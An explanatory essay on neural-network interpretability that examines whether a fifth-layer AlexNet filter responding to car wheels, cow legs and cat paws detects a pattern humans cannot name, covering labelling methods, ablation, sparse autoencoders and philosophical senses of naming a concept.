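# Do neural network units respond to patterns that humans cannot name?

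## Filters, activations and how people put labels on them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "bicycle", by passing numbers through layers of small computing elements called units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it and puts out one number, called its activation. Researchers say that a unit responds to an input when its activation is high. Training sets the weights that determine which inputs a unit responds to, so the people who built the network do not know these inputs in advance. They find out by inspecting the trained network, and they usually record the answer as a label, which is a word or short description such as "wheel", "fur" or "vertical line".

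Some units are hard to label. One unit in an image network responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws, which have no obvious link. It may detect a single pattern they all share that people have no word for, or it may respond to several unrelated patterns. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what a unit computes and how people assign labels.

### What a filter computes

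Convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition, apply one small grid of weights at every position of an image. The grid is a filter, and it is the typical unit of such a network. To the computer, a grey image is a grid of brightness values. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe how the filter slides across that grid. At each stop every weight multiplies the value beneath it, and the sum of the products is the output for that stop. Take a patch of 4×4 pixels in which 0 is dark and 1 is bright, and a 3×3 filter with −1 down its left side and +1 down its right:

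| Image patch | Filter | Sums | Activation map |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 1 1 0 | −1 0 +1 | +3 −3 | 3 0 |
| 0 1 1 0 | −1 0 +1 | +2 −2 | 2 0 |
| 0 1 1 0 | −1 0 +1 | | |
| 0 0 0 0 | | | |

The patch shows a bright bar two pixels wide. With the filter in the top left corner, its left column covers three dark pixels and contributes nothing, while its right column covers three bright ones, so the sum is 3. One pixel further right, the left column covers bright pixels and the right column dark ones, so the sum is −3. One row down, the filter extends past the end of the bar, and the same two positions give 2 and −2. Many image networks then replace negative sums with zero, an operation known as ReLU, which removes the bar's right-hand edge, where brightness falls. The resulting grid is the filter's activation map, which shows where brightness rises from left to right and how strongly.

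A colour image has three grids, and a deeper layer receives one grid from each filter in the previous layer. Each filter has a separate set of weights for each grid it receives, and the results are added into one map. This lets later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. For example, a filter with positive weights on a map of vertical edges and a map of horizontal edges responds most at corners, where the two meet.

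AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari list these counts in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), where they search the network for filters that respond to parts of objects. A fifth-layer filter covers only a 3×3 window, but its inputs are maps from the fourth layer, whose filters already respond to combinations of combinations, so its weights mean little to a person who looks at them directly. Each of the fifth layer's 256 filters produces a 13×13 map, so the layer puts out 43,264 activations per image.

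The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive its width in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filters in layer l, and s is a layer's stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. Two layers of 3×3 filters with a stride of 1 give a field 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. Larger strides in AlexNet's early layers widen the field quickly. A pooling step follows the fifth layer and keeps only the highest value in each small window. After that step, each value depends on a square of the image 195 pixels wide.

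Pixels near the middle of that square affect the activation more, because more paths connect them to it. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured how much of the square matters in two networks with AlexNet's architecture. They took the images that most activated a unit, covered an 11×11-pixel patch at about 5,000 places in each, and recorded how much the activation changed. The region that mattered was about 70 pixels wide, roughly an eighth of the theoretical area, so anyone who labels a unit from its full receptive field is looking mostly at pixels that have little effect on it.

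### Finding what a unit responds to

The simplest way to label a unit is to run a large set of images through the network, rank them by the unit's activation and look at the highest-ranked ones, called the unit's top-activating examples. A person then decides what these images have in common. Zhou and colleagues gave this job to paid online workers, who saw the 60 top image regions for a unit, named a theme and marked the images that did not fit it. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme.

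Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues got a much lower figure. Their annotators saw the ten images that most activated a filter, within one object class at a time, with the activating region highlighted. They judged whether the region systematically covered the same concept, which could be a part, a colour or something else. On average, fewer than one filter in five passed. Some of the gap is probably because these annotators could answer that there was no common concept, while the workers in the earlier study had to supply a theme.

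The instructions people receive also affect the labels they give. Volunteers in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) had to say whether a unit's images had an object, animal or place in common, and to name it in simple terms, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish". Under those rules, a unit that responds to stripes would get no label. Even a label that everyone accepts can be wrong. Räz (2023), a philosopher, points out in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that the same image region has several meanings. Where people see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

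*DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts in a polysemantic unit (one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things), notes that a longer list of top-activating inputs includes weaker activations and may reveal more of those concepts. Labels for units in language models are often based on short lists, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites earlier work in which using more than five to ten top texts brought little improvement. Even a unit with no real preference has a top ten, so *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares top activations with the unit's median and treats a low ratio as a sign that the unit has no clear preference.

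Top examples are also a poor test of a finished label. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that a label can fit every top example but miss the unit's weaker responses, or cover many inputs that leave the unit inactive. Raters also make mistakes. About 13% of individual ratings were wrong even on units that the researchers had picked for their unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard".

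The main alternative is to make an image instead of finding one. Activation maximisation starts from random noise, works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would increase the unit's activation, shifts every pixel a little in that direction, and repeats. Each step replaces the image x with x + η∇a(x), where a(x) is the activation, ∇a(x) is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and η is the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that this method separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. The photographs that most activate a wheel unit will be full of roads, but an optimised image doesn't have to include a road.

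Without constraints, optimising an image to activate a unit produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything. Researchers therefore penalise fine detail, require the image to keep activating the unit after small shifts and rotations, or use a second model to keep it close to real photographs. These are all human decisions about what a reasonable image looks like, and using a second model makes it hard to tell what came from the unit under study. People also decide how many images to make. For one unit, a single optimised image had eyes and downward curves and suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues optimised several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the images mostly shared the texture of fur. The dataset images that activated the unit most strongly fit this pattern too, and one showed a spoon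 with a colour and texture much like the fur's. For another unit, the same procedure produced cats, foxes and cars.

Researchers also have to choose which image to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies activation maximisation to a model of brain responses. Of the images from five runs for a face-selective brain area, the one with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection. This gives clearer pictures, but it also lets the expectation of a face influence the choice.

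Synthetic images help people predict a filter's activation, but no more than natural images do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants studied reference images for a filter and then picked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time after seeing natural images and 82% after synthetic ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The new photographs came from the extremes of the activation range, so these scores are close to the best that people could do. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested a harder task, predicting how covering part of an image would change the activation. It reports 67% accuracy with synthetic images, about the same with dataset examples, and 60% with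 no reference images.

Photographs may activate a unit only weakly, while images optimised to activate it strongly may resemble nothing in nature. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to balance realism and activation in DINOv3, a recent vision model. They generate images with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(βs(x)), where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. A person still has to say what the resulting images show.

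### Finding what a unit does

Top examples and optimised images show what makes a unit respond, but not what the rest of the network does with the response. Researchers study that by ablation, which means setting the unit's output to zero (for a filter, the whole activation map), running the network again and comparing the results. If accuracy falls on bicycles but not on cats, the unit contributed to recognising bicycles.

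Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, defines representation so that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or manipulating the unit changes the part the concept plays in the network's predictions. Freiesleben concludes that units labeled with a concept often respond to it only weakly and do not share its functional role.

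A small effect from zeroing a unit is hard to interpret. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) used a procedure called network dissection to match the units of a scene-recognition network against 1,825 concepts, and found more than one unit for "airplane". Zeroing one of them may change little because the others still respond to airplanes.

### Features that spread over many units

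A network can spread a piece of information across several units. At any one position, the 256 filters of AlexNet's fifth layer give 256 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per filter. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network's activations register, may lie along one of these axes or along any other direction in the space. Suppose a direction gives a weight of 0.6 to unit A and 0.8 to unit B. An image with activations of 5 and 0 scores 3 on this direction, and an image with activations of 3 and 4 scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The second image scores higher on the direction even though it activates unit A less, so the direction and unit A will have different top-activating examples. Olah and colleagues found that even random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single units.

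The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Its encoder computes a strength fᵢ for each feature, using ReLU to turn negative values into zero. Its decoder rebuilds the list of activations x as b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, trained one on 8 billion samples from a small language model with 512 units and examined 4,096 of its features in detail in *Towards Monosemanticity*. There are more features than units because the method assumes superposition, which means that a layer stores more features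 than it has units. One unit of the language model had responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. People still have to label the features, and *Towards Monosemanticity* takes no position on whether networks are really composed of them or whether they are a convenient description after the fact.

Many units still lack a good label. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), automatic labelling of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produced descriptions that correlated well with the behaviour of more than 1,000 units but failed for the vast majority. Labelling may fail because a unit responds to several unrelated things, so that no single label is right, because the examples were too few or badly chosen, or because the unit responds to one definite pattern that no human word describes.

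## The filter that responded to wheels, legs and paws

The filter that responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws is in the fifth layer of a version of AlexNet that detects objects. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari were testing whether image networks learn the parts of objects, such as wheels and heads, without being given labels for those parts. Other researchers had concluded that they do after looking at the strongest responses of a few filters. In 2016 Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues checked this conclusion against photographs with annotated parts. They found the filter a year later, when they revised the paper and added a second evaluation in which people looked at the responses of every filter in the layer. They give it only a few sentences and do not identify it by number, so any explanation of it depends heavily on how they collected their data.

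### Turning filters into part detectors

The first evaluation used PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs in which people had outlined the parts of each object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues merged near-duplicate parts, such as front-left and back-left wheels, and dropped very small or rare ones, leaving 105 parts in 16 object classes. The network had learned to detect objects from photographs in the same collection, but without the part outlines.

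For each filter and each part, the researchers measured how well the filter's activation map predicts where the part is. Every local peak in the map counts as one detection. A peak gives only a rough location, because the receptive field of a fifth-layer filter covers most of the object. The researchers therefore fitted a correction for each pair of filter and part, which uses the peak's position and the 3×3 block of activations around it to predict the centre, width and height of a box around the part. With this correction, a filter that always peaks slightly above a wheel can still count as a wheel detector. A detection is correct if the predicted box and the annotated box have an overlap of at least 0.4, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

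The score, called average precision, is computed by ranking a filter's detections from highest to lowest activation. When a detection finds a new instance of the part, that instance is given the share of detections so far that were correct. Instances the filter never finds count as zero, and the score is the average over all instances. If the photographs contain four wheels and only the first and third detections are correct, the score is (1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 42%.

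The best single fifth-layer filter for each part scored 19.0% on average, or 6.1% without the box correction. Since one filter may respond to only some views of a part, the researchers also used a genetic algorithm to look for good combinations. It started with 200 random sets of filters and repeatedly recombined and altered the ones that scored best. After 100 rounds, the best sets contained about 19 filters on average and scored 24.2%. The same search in the first layer reached 9.6%. Using all 256 fifth-layer filters at once scored only 9.2%, because most of them peak in the wrong places for any given part.

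A part counted as emerging in the network if its best combination of fifth-layer filters scored above 30%, a threshold that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call generous. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed. Most were large, like torsos and heads, or useful for recognising the object, like the wheels of vehicles. Under a more lenient test, which ignores false alarms and requires only that a combination find more than half of a part's instances, 71 parts passed. So for many parts, the network has filters that respond to the part but also to many other things.

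The best fifth-layer filter for car wheels scored 35.4%, the best for cow legs 17.8%, and the best for cat paws 1.5%, so whichever filter responded to all three scored no more than 1.5% on paws. People could still have seen it respond to paws in its top examples. If the photographs contained 500 paws, a filter would score 2% if its ten strongest detections all landed on paws and it found no others. But the filter must either miss most paws, respond to many other regions of cats, or locate paws too loosely for the predicted boxes to fit.

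This evaluation could not have revealed the filter's mixed responses. The researchers tested car-wheel detectors only on pictures of cars and cow-leg detectors only on pictures of cows, so responding to both wheels and legs would not lower a filter's score on either test.

### What the annotators saw

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as car door handles, and a filter could respond to one of those. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore began their second evaluation with the filters, showing annotators a filter's ten top images from one class at a time. The highlighted areas had to cover the same concept in at least seven of the ten images to count as systematic. Annotators could answer with a semantic part (a part that people can recognise and name), background, something else, no common concept, or not sure. If they saw a concept, they also typed a name for it.

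With 256 filters and 16 classes, there were 4,096 questions. Two expert annotators each took half of the classes, plus one class from the other's half as a check. They agreed on 79% of the questions they both answered. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call this agreement high, but "no common concept" was by far the most frequent answer, so two people answering at random in the experiment's overall proportions would agree about 62% of the time. The check also compared only the type of answer, so it provides little evidence of whether two people would have typed the same name.

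The table gives the average result per class. The right-hand column covers the few filters whose ablation most affects the network's recognition of the class.

| Annotators' answer | All 256 filters | Most influential filters |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Semantic part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Another concept | 10% | 30% |
| No common concept | 78% | 18% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because the table omits the "not sure" answers.

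People recognised 59 of the 105 annotated parts in the filters' responses, including 24 of the 34 that had passed the 30% threshold in the box measurements. Most of the other ten were missing because of how people name things. Four were animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower words such as "back" and "belly", and four were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus. The annotators also named 29 parts that the dataset does not mark, including a bicycle's spokes, a car's grill and the base of a bottle. The human test was easier to pass because a filter had to be consistent only in its ten strongest responses per class. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found parts so widely for the same reason.

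"Another concept" most often meant a colour or a texture, but it also included regions that no single word covers. One filter responded to the area between a dog's eyes and nose, another to the legs and beak of birds, and a third to the top of a train together with the sky above it. The annotators described these regions in a few words, so a region that a filter responds to can be easy to describe even when its boundaries don't match those of a named part.

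The 78% figure is an average over classes, and a filter that responds to cats' heads may well show no common concept in pictures of cars. In the doctoral thesis *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection*, which includes the same experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia (2017) also reports that 131 of the 256 filters, about half, responded to a semantic part in at least one class. Seven percent of 4,096 questions is about 287 part labels, so those filters had slightly more than two each on average.

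Filters therefore commonly had part labels in two or three classes, and the labels often matched. Filter 236, for example, responded to the legs of cows, sheep and horses. Background filters were even more consistent across classes, and one responded to grass in most classes that people photograph outdoors. The filter that responded to wheels, legs and paws stands out because its labels differ. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues present it as one of several filters whose labels did not match across classes, but they do not say how many there were.

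### Whether unnamed filters are noise

If a filter has no recognisable concept, one possibility is that training left it with no useful function. The researchers tested the importance of each filter by ablation. If sᵢ is the network's score for the correct class of image i, and sᵢʲ is the score without filter j, the importance of the filter for a class is the average drop over all N images of that class:

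δⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢʲ)

The paper defined a filter as discriminative for a class if its δⱼ was more than two standard deviations, measured over the 256 filters. On average, nine filters per class met this condition. A relative threshold like this will pick out some filters in almost any network. If the δⱼ values followed a normal distribution centred on zero, about six of the 256 filters would pass.

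Zeroing whole groups of filters gave better evidence that these nine matter. With all filters in place, the average score for the correct class was 69.2. Zeroing the discriminative filters lowered it by 48.6, while zeroing all the others, about 247 per class, lowered it by 28.8. The two drops add up to more than the original score, so neither is a share of it.

In the table, 40% of these influential filters responded to a semantic part, compared with 7% of all filters. But 18%, or one or two filters per class, showed no common concept. These are unlikely to be noise, because removing any one of them lowers the score by an unusually large amount compared with the rest of the 256 filters.

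Unlike the filter that responded to wheels, legs and paws, a typical unnamed filter on its own hardly affects the score for the class in which it has no name. Each class has about 200 unnamed filters, and fewer than one in a hundred of them is influential, compared with about one in five of the filters that respond to a part.

A small effect like this does not show that the filter is noise. Roughly four in five of the 247 less influential filters had no common concept, and setting the output of all 247 to zero lowered the network's performance by 28.8 points. However, some of them had clear labels, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did not zero the unnamed ones alone. Their measure also covers only the score of the correct class, and zeroing some filters raises that score. Gonzalez-Garcia suggests that such a filter might respond to an ear shape that cats and dogs share but that is more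 common in cats. In a picture of a dog, it would push the network towards "cat", so removing it helps, although the same filter could be useful for recognising cats.

The lack of a label is therefore weak evidence in either direction. An unnamed filter may detect something that people failed to recognise, influence other classes, or do very little. The researchers do not report whether the filter that responded to wheels, legs and paws was influential for any class, so it remains untested against Freiesleben's requirement that removing a unit change the concept's role in the network's predictions.

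### The argument for an unnamed pattern

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the filter responds to several types of stimuli at once, possibly because of "a higher order stimulus of which humans are not aware". They do not develop the idea. Written out in steps, the argument would run as follows:

1. The filter's strongest responses fall on wheels in pictures of cars, on legs in pictures of cows and on paws in pictures of cats.
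2. The filter applies a single set of weights everywhere, so the things that activate it strongly must have something in common.
3. Wheels, legs and paws have nothing in common for which people have a word.
4. Therefore the filter responds to a common pattern that people cannot name.

This shared-pattern explanation is somewhat plausible at first, because training adjusts a filter's weights to reduce the network's errors in recognising objects, and nothing in that process requires the filter to match a human word. The filter for the top of a train and the sky shows that a network can respond consistently to a region that cuts across the parts people name. If some filters respond to patterns that take a phrase to describe, others might respond to patterns that people cannot describe at all.

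The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold, and there is reason to doubt each of them.

**A filter with one set of weights can respond to more than one pattern.** A fifth-layer filter adds up weighted values from many fourth-layer maps, and different maps can produce the same total. For example, a filter might have a weight of 1 on each of three maps, one active at spokes, one at upright poles and one at rows of toes. If any one of these maps has an activation of 4 and the others are at zero, the sum is 4. The three kinds of image region all make the sum high, but they need not have anything else in common.

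The mixture explanation is that the filter responds to several separate patterns, so there is no hidden pattern to name. Superposition would be one reason for a network to combine patterns like this. Combining them would also have caused little ambiguity in this network, because each input was a crop around one object. A response that could indicate either a wheel or a leg is rarely ambiguous once other filters have responded to a car's windows or a cow's head. The researchers' remark about several types of stimuli fits the mixture and shared-pattern explanations equally well, and only their suggestion of a higher-order stimulus favours a shared pattern.

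**The three labels may come partly from the experiment's method.** A crop of a cat contains only a few regions to choose from, mainly the head, body, legs, tail and a little background. A filter that detects wheels will still have ten highest-ranked pictures of cats, even if they all activate it weakly. If the paws look slightly more like wheels than the ears do, an annotator will type "paw". The label would then describe a weak response that plays no part in recognising cats.

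This explanation fits the very low score of every fifth-layer filter on cat paws and the finding that most of the influential filters for cats respond to parts of the head. Classes also shared a limited number of influential filters. With nine filters for each of 16 classes, there could have been up to 144 different filters, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted 105. A filter that matters a great deal for cars may therefore do little for cows and cats.

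Differences in wording could make the filter's responses look more varied than they were. The annotators typed whatever name came to mind, and the lower end of a limb is a "paw" on a cat but may well be a "leg" on a cow. The label "limb" covers both, so the only remaining difference is between limbs and wheels.

This explanation is limited, however, because seven or more of the ten cat pictures had to show the same thing, which is unlikely if a filter's weak responses are random. Something made paws activate the filter more than ears or tails did. It could be a second, unrelated pattern or some resemblance between paws and wheels. If it is a resemblance, the question of what they share remains, in a weaker form.

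The property that wheels, legs and paws share may have an ordinary name. People find it hard to link them as kinds of object parts, but easier when they think about where these parts are in a picture.

### Where the object meets the ground

Wheels, legs and paws are usually at the bottom of an object, so the filter may respond to an object's lower edge or to where it touches the ground. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues neither proposed nor tested this conjecture, but their method makes it worth considering.

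The researchers cropped each object to its annotated box plus a narrow margin of background, then stretched the crop to a fixed size. The network had also learned from boxes around objects. The researchers explain that this common frame makes parts easier to learn, because the same part appears at a similar size and position each time. It also lines up different parts of different objects. The wheels of a car, the legs of a standing cow and the paws of a standing cat all end up near the lower edge, with a strip of ground beneath them. If a filter responded to the contact between object and ground, an annotator looking at ten cars would see ten highlighted wheels and type "wheel". The same filter would be labeled "leg" for cows and "paw" for cats.

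A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so it cannot directly detect that something is at the bottom of the image. It would need a visible cue, such as the texture of an object above the texture of road or grass, or a narrow dark shape that ends in a shadow. The receptive field of a fifth-layer filter is large enough to include both the object and the ground. AlexNet also pads the edges of its maps with zeros before applying the filters of its later layers, which gives filters near the edge some information about position.

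Other filters in the same layer respond to similar things. The one for the top of a train and the sky responds to a boundary between object and background, but at the object's upper edge instead of its lower edge. Some of the influential filters for bicycles respond to the bottom of the wheel, and others respond to road or grass. A filter for the place where an object meets the ground would resemble these, but that does not show that the filter for wheels, legs and paws is one.

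The labels fit the ground-contact version of the conjecture better than the lower-edge version. A car's lower edge also includes its bumper and the underside of its body, so a filter that responded to the whole edge would probably not have been labeled "wheel" in seven of ten pictures.

Cats are a bigger problem for both versions. As Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note, photographs of pets are often close-ups that hide much of the body, and a cat lying down may have its paws in the middle of the crop. If the filter responded as strongly to raised paws as to paws on the floor, contact with the ground could not be the explanation. The filter's low score on cat paws might support the conjecture, which predicts that the filter will miss paws that aren't on the ground, but almost any explanation that makes the filter a poor paw detector also predicts a low score.

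The conjecture can also be tested on the other 13 classes. Bottles, potted plants and people stand on something too, so if the conjecture is right, the same filter should have responded to the base of the bottle, the bottom of the pot and the feet. "Base" is among the names that annotators typed for bottles, but the paper does not report which filter received it. Looking up the annotators' answers for this filter on the remaining classes would be an easy first check, and showing the network the same crops upside down would test the conjecture more directly.

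If the conjecture is right, the pattern can be described in a few words, and the annotators missed it because they saw one class of images at a time. For each class, the natural answer was the name of a part. Nobody showed them the wheels, legs and paws together and asked what all thirty images had in common. The premise that people have no word for the shared property therefore rests on the researchers' later comparison of the labels.

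## What it means that people cannot name a pattern

If the ground-contact conjecture is right, what wheels, legs and paws share has no single English word but can be described in a few. Whether people "cannot name" this pattern depends on what counts as a name. The phrase has at least four senses, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

### Four senses of "cannot name"

In the weakest sense, people cannot name a pattern when no single word for it exists. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch word "gezelligheid". English has no equivalent word, but the paper explains it in about a dozen words as a feeling of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company. Similarly, the AlexNet filter for the top of a train and the sky above it can be described in a phrase, so the lack of a single word shows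 little about what people can understand.

In a stronger sense, people cannot name a pattern when no short description would let another person reproduce the grouping on new examples. Psychologists design groupings that are hard to describe in this way. *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* gives the example of a category whose members are mostly small, mostly round and mostly shiny, with no single feature that decides membership, though even this is not very hard to put into words. *Ego depletion interferes with rule-defined category learning but not non-rule-defined category learning* gives a better example, using striped patches that vary in the tilt and fineness of their stripes. If fineness alone decides the group, "fine stripes" is a good description. If the group depends on how tilt and fineness combine, an exact rule would have to compare two measurements, and a reader could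 hardly apply it by eye.

According to one prominent theory, people learn categories through two separate mental systems, one that uses verbal rules and one that associates examples with responses. If that is right, people should be able to learn some categories that they cannot describe.

In the next sense, people can sort new examples correctly but cannot say how. A grouping is learnable if people can extend it to new examples after seeing some, whether or not they have words for it. The standard example is sorting day-old chicks by sex. Experts do this at a glance, and *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they claim to have no idea how they decide in many cases.

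However, the difference between male and female chicks can be described briefly. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), an expert who had sorted 55 million chicks circled the critical region on a set of photographs. The researchers saw that a tiny bump there was rounded in males and pointed or flat in females, and they put this in a one-page instruction sheet. Novices judged 18 photographs, chosen to include rare and difficult types, and got 60.5% right. After about a minute with the instructions, they got 84% right, while novices who took the test twice without them did not improve. Five professionals scored 72% on the same photographs, though they do far better at work, where they can press on a live chick to see the bump more clearly.

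None of the professionals remembered seeing such a diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked the results. The claim that experts cannot say how they sort chicks is different from the claim that no short description exists. Only the first was ever plausible, and it was only partly true, since some of the professionals described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

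In the strongest sense, people cannot name a pattern because they cannot perceive it at all. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. It was right for 86.5% of photographs in the internal test and 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere, although clinicians knew of no feature in such photographs that distinguishes the sexes. Ophthalmologists have since learned to see part of the difference, doing no better than chance before training and clearly better afterwards. People may therefore fail to perceive a pattern because they have not yet learned to look for it.

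### The sense that the wheel, leg and paw remark needs

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggested that their filter might respond to a stimulus "of which humans are not aware". But people can be aware of a stimulus without having a word or a short description for it. For example, a person can see that two cousins look alike without being able to describe the likeness.

The remark is true only if people who look at the wheels, legs and paws side by side fail to notice what they have in common. They might be unable to pick out further images that activate the filter, or they might do so without knowing what guides their choices. The annotators had no trouble seeing and naming the regions, so the difficulty would be in seeing how the regions resemble each other.

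The experiment supports only the weakest sense, because the annotators never saw the three kinds of region together and nobody tested whether people could extend the collection to new images.

### When a concept counts as human

Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. A pattern that two annotators cannot name could therefore still be a human concept, since someone else, such as a vet or a car designer, might recognise it.

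The requirement to communicate is harder to apply. A chick sorter might always be right but only be able to teach by correcting a pupil's mistakes. If that counts as effective communication, every learnable grouping can become a human concept. If communication has to be verbal, the sorter's concept is not human until someone like Biederman puts it into words. Freiesleben's definition does not settle whether communication must be verbal, so it is unclear whether groupings that people can learn but not describe are human concepts.

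The set of human concepts also changes over time. Freiesleben points out that "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and that people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts about hunting that nobody understands today. Similarly, a machine-only concept (a grouping that a network uses but that matches no human concept) stops being machine-only once someone learns it and can explain it.

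The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts a pattern with no natural human description as a concept, as long as it forms a coherent, reusable unit of information in the network. The survey adds that most research looks for concepts that people readily understand, and that the others remain underexplored.

People may be able to name a feature even if they do not use it. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could rely on their shapes, shoelaces, a texture typical of sweaters or accidental features of the dataset such as the background. People do not rely on the texture, probably because other features are easier to recognise from a distance, but they can see it and may well have a word for it. Freiesleben speculates that people leave many more useful concepts unused than they use. Even if that is true, people might be able to describe most of the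 unused ones.

Freiesleben sets two conditions for a unit to represent a concept, coactivation and functional role. For example, if part of a network represents addition, it is active whenever the network adds (coactivation), and the network cannot add without it (functional role).

It is hard to test whether a unit coactivates with a pattern that has no name. To test a wheel unit, people mark the wheels in a set of photographs and compare the marks with the unit's activations. Nobody can mark the examples of a machine-only concept. If researchers instead define the concept as whatever activates the unit, the unit passes the test automatically. Freiesleben notices this problem in a method that uses example images to search a network for a known concept. The method cannot find non-human concepts because someone must first supply the examples.

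Without a name for the pattern, people could still learn the grouping from some of the unit's examples and then mark which new images belong to it, or a second network could provide an independent standard. The functional-role condition is easier to test because ablation requires no name. But ablation shows only that the unit affects the network's output, and a unit that responds to three unrelated patterns can affect the output as much as a unit that responds to one.

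### Concepts as sets of inputs

Another approach is to define a concept without referring to names. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as the set of things it applies to, a view called class nominalism. They choose this over the Platonic view, on which a concept is an abstract entity that exists independently of its instances, because researchers already label units by looking at sets of examples.

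If aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on input x, the unit's own concept is the set of inputs that activate it:

Nᵢ = {x : aᵢ(x) > 0}

A human concept is also a set, C, such as all images of wheels. Interpreting a unit means looking for a human concept whose set matches Nᵢ. The mismatch consists of the inputs that are in only one of the two sets.

Suppose a unit is active on exactly 100 image regions: 40 wheels, 30 legs and 30 paws, and the dataset contains no other wheels, legs or paws. The label "wheel" then has a mismatch of 60. If English had a word for exactly these 100 regions, that word would have no mismatch, and the unit would no longer count as polysemantic, even though the network would be the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a unit is polysemantic only relative to the human vocabulary.

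This usefully corrects the idea that polysemanticity is simply a fact about a unit. However, the set of inputs that activate a unit depends on the chosen activation threshold. A unit may be weakly active in many places, so a low threshold can produce a much larger set than a high one. The same unit could match "wheel" at a high threshold and nothing nameable at a low one.

A set also doesn't show why its members belong together. Freiesleben describes a collection of images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. "Basketball" and "orange" apply to the same images in that collection, and only new inputs, such as a carrot or a blue basketball, can distinguish the two. The shared-pattern explanation is a claim about why a unit responds to its inputs, so a list of those inputs cannot confirm or refute it.

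### What separates a list from a pattern

If a concept is just a set, people can name any concept by listing its members or their kinds. "Wheel or leg or paw" would then be a good name for what activates the filter. Some labelling tools are designed to produce names of this form. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language-model agents to propose a broad explanation of a unit, split it into single conditions and group the related ones, so a polysemantic unit gets several descriptions.

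If a list counts as a name, every unit can be named, but so can a hundred images drawn at random, which makes the word "name" useless. The shared-pattern explanation therefore needs a standard for telling a pattern from a list. Three candidates are brevity, extension to new cases and usefulness for prediction.

**Brevity.** Short rules seem to help people learn. *Comparing methods of category learning* used the same category structures with two sets of pictures. People described one set in more compact verbal rules, and they also learned that set better. But the length of a description depends on which words a language has. "Parent" is two words shorter than "mother or father" and covers the same people. Whether a description grows as new cases arrive is more informative than its length. If the filter also responds to the bases of bottles and the bottoms of flowerpots, the list grows from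 three items to five, while "where the object meets the ground" stays the same length.

A pattern makes predictions about things that nobody used to work out the label. The ground-contact description predicts that the filter will respond to the feet of a chair but not to a cat's raised paw. The list includes every paw and leaves out chairs. Testing the filter on more wheels would not separate the two descriptions, because both predict a response. The test cases have to fit one description but not the other.

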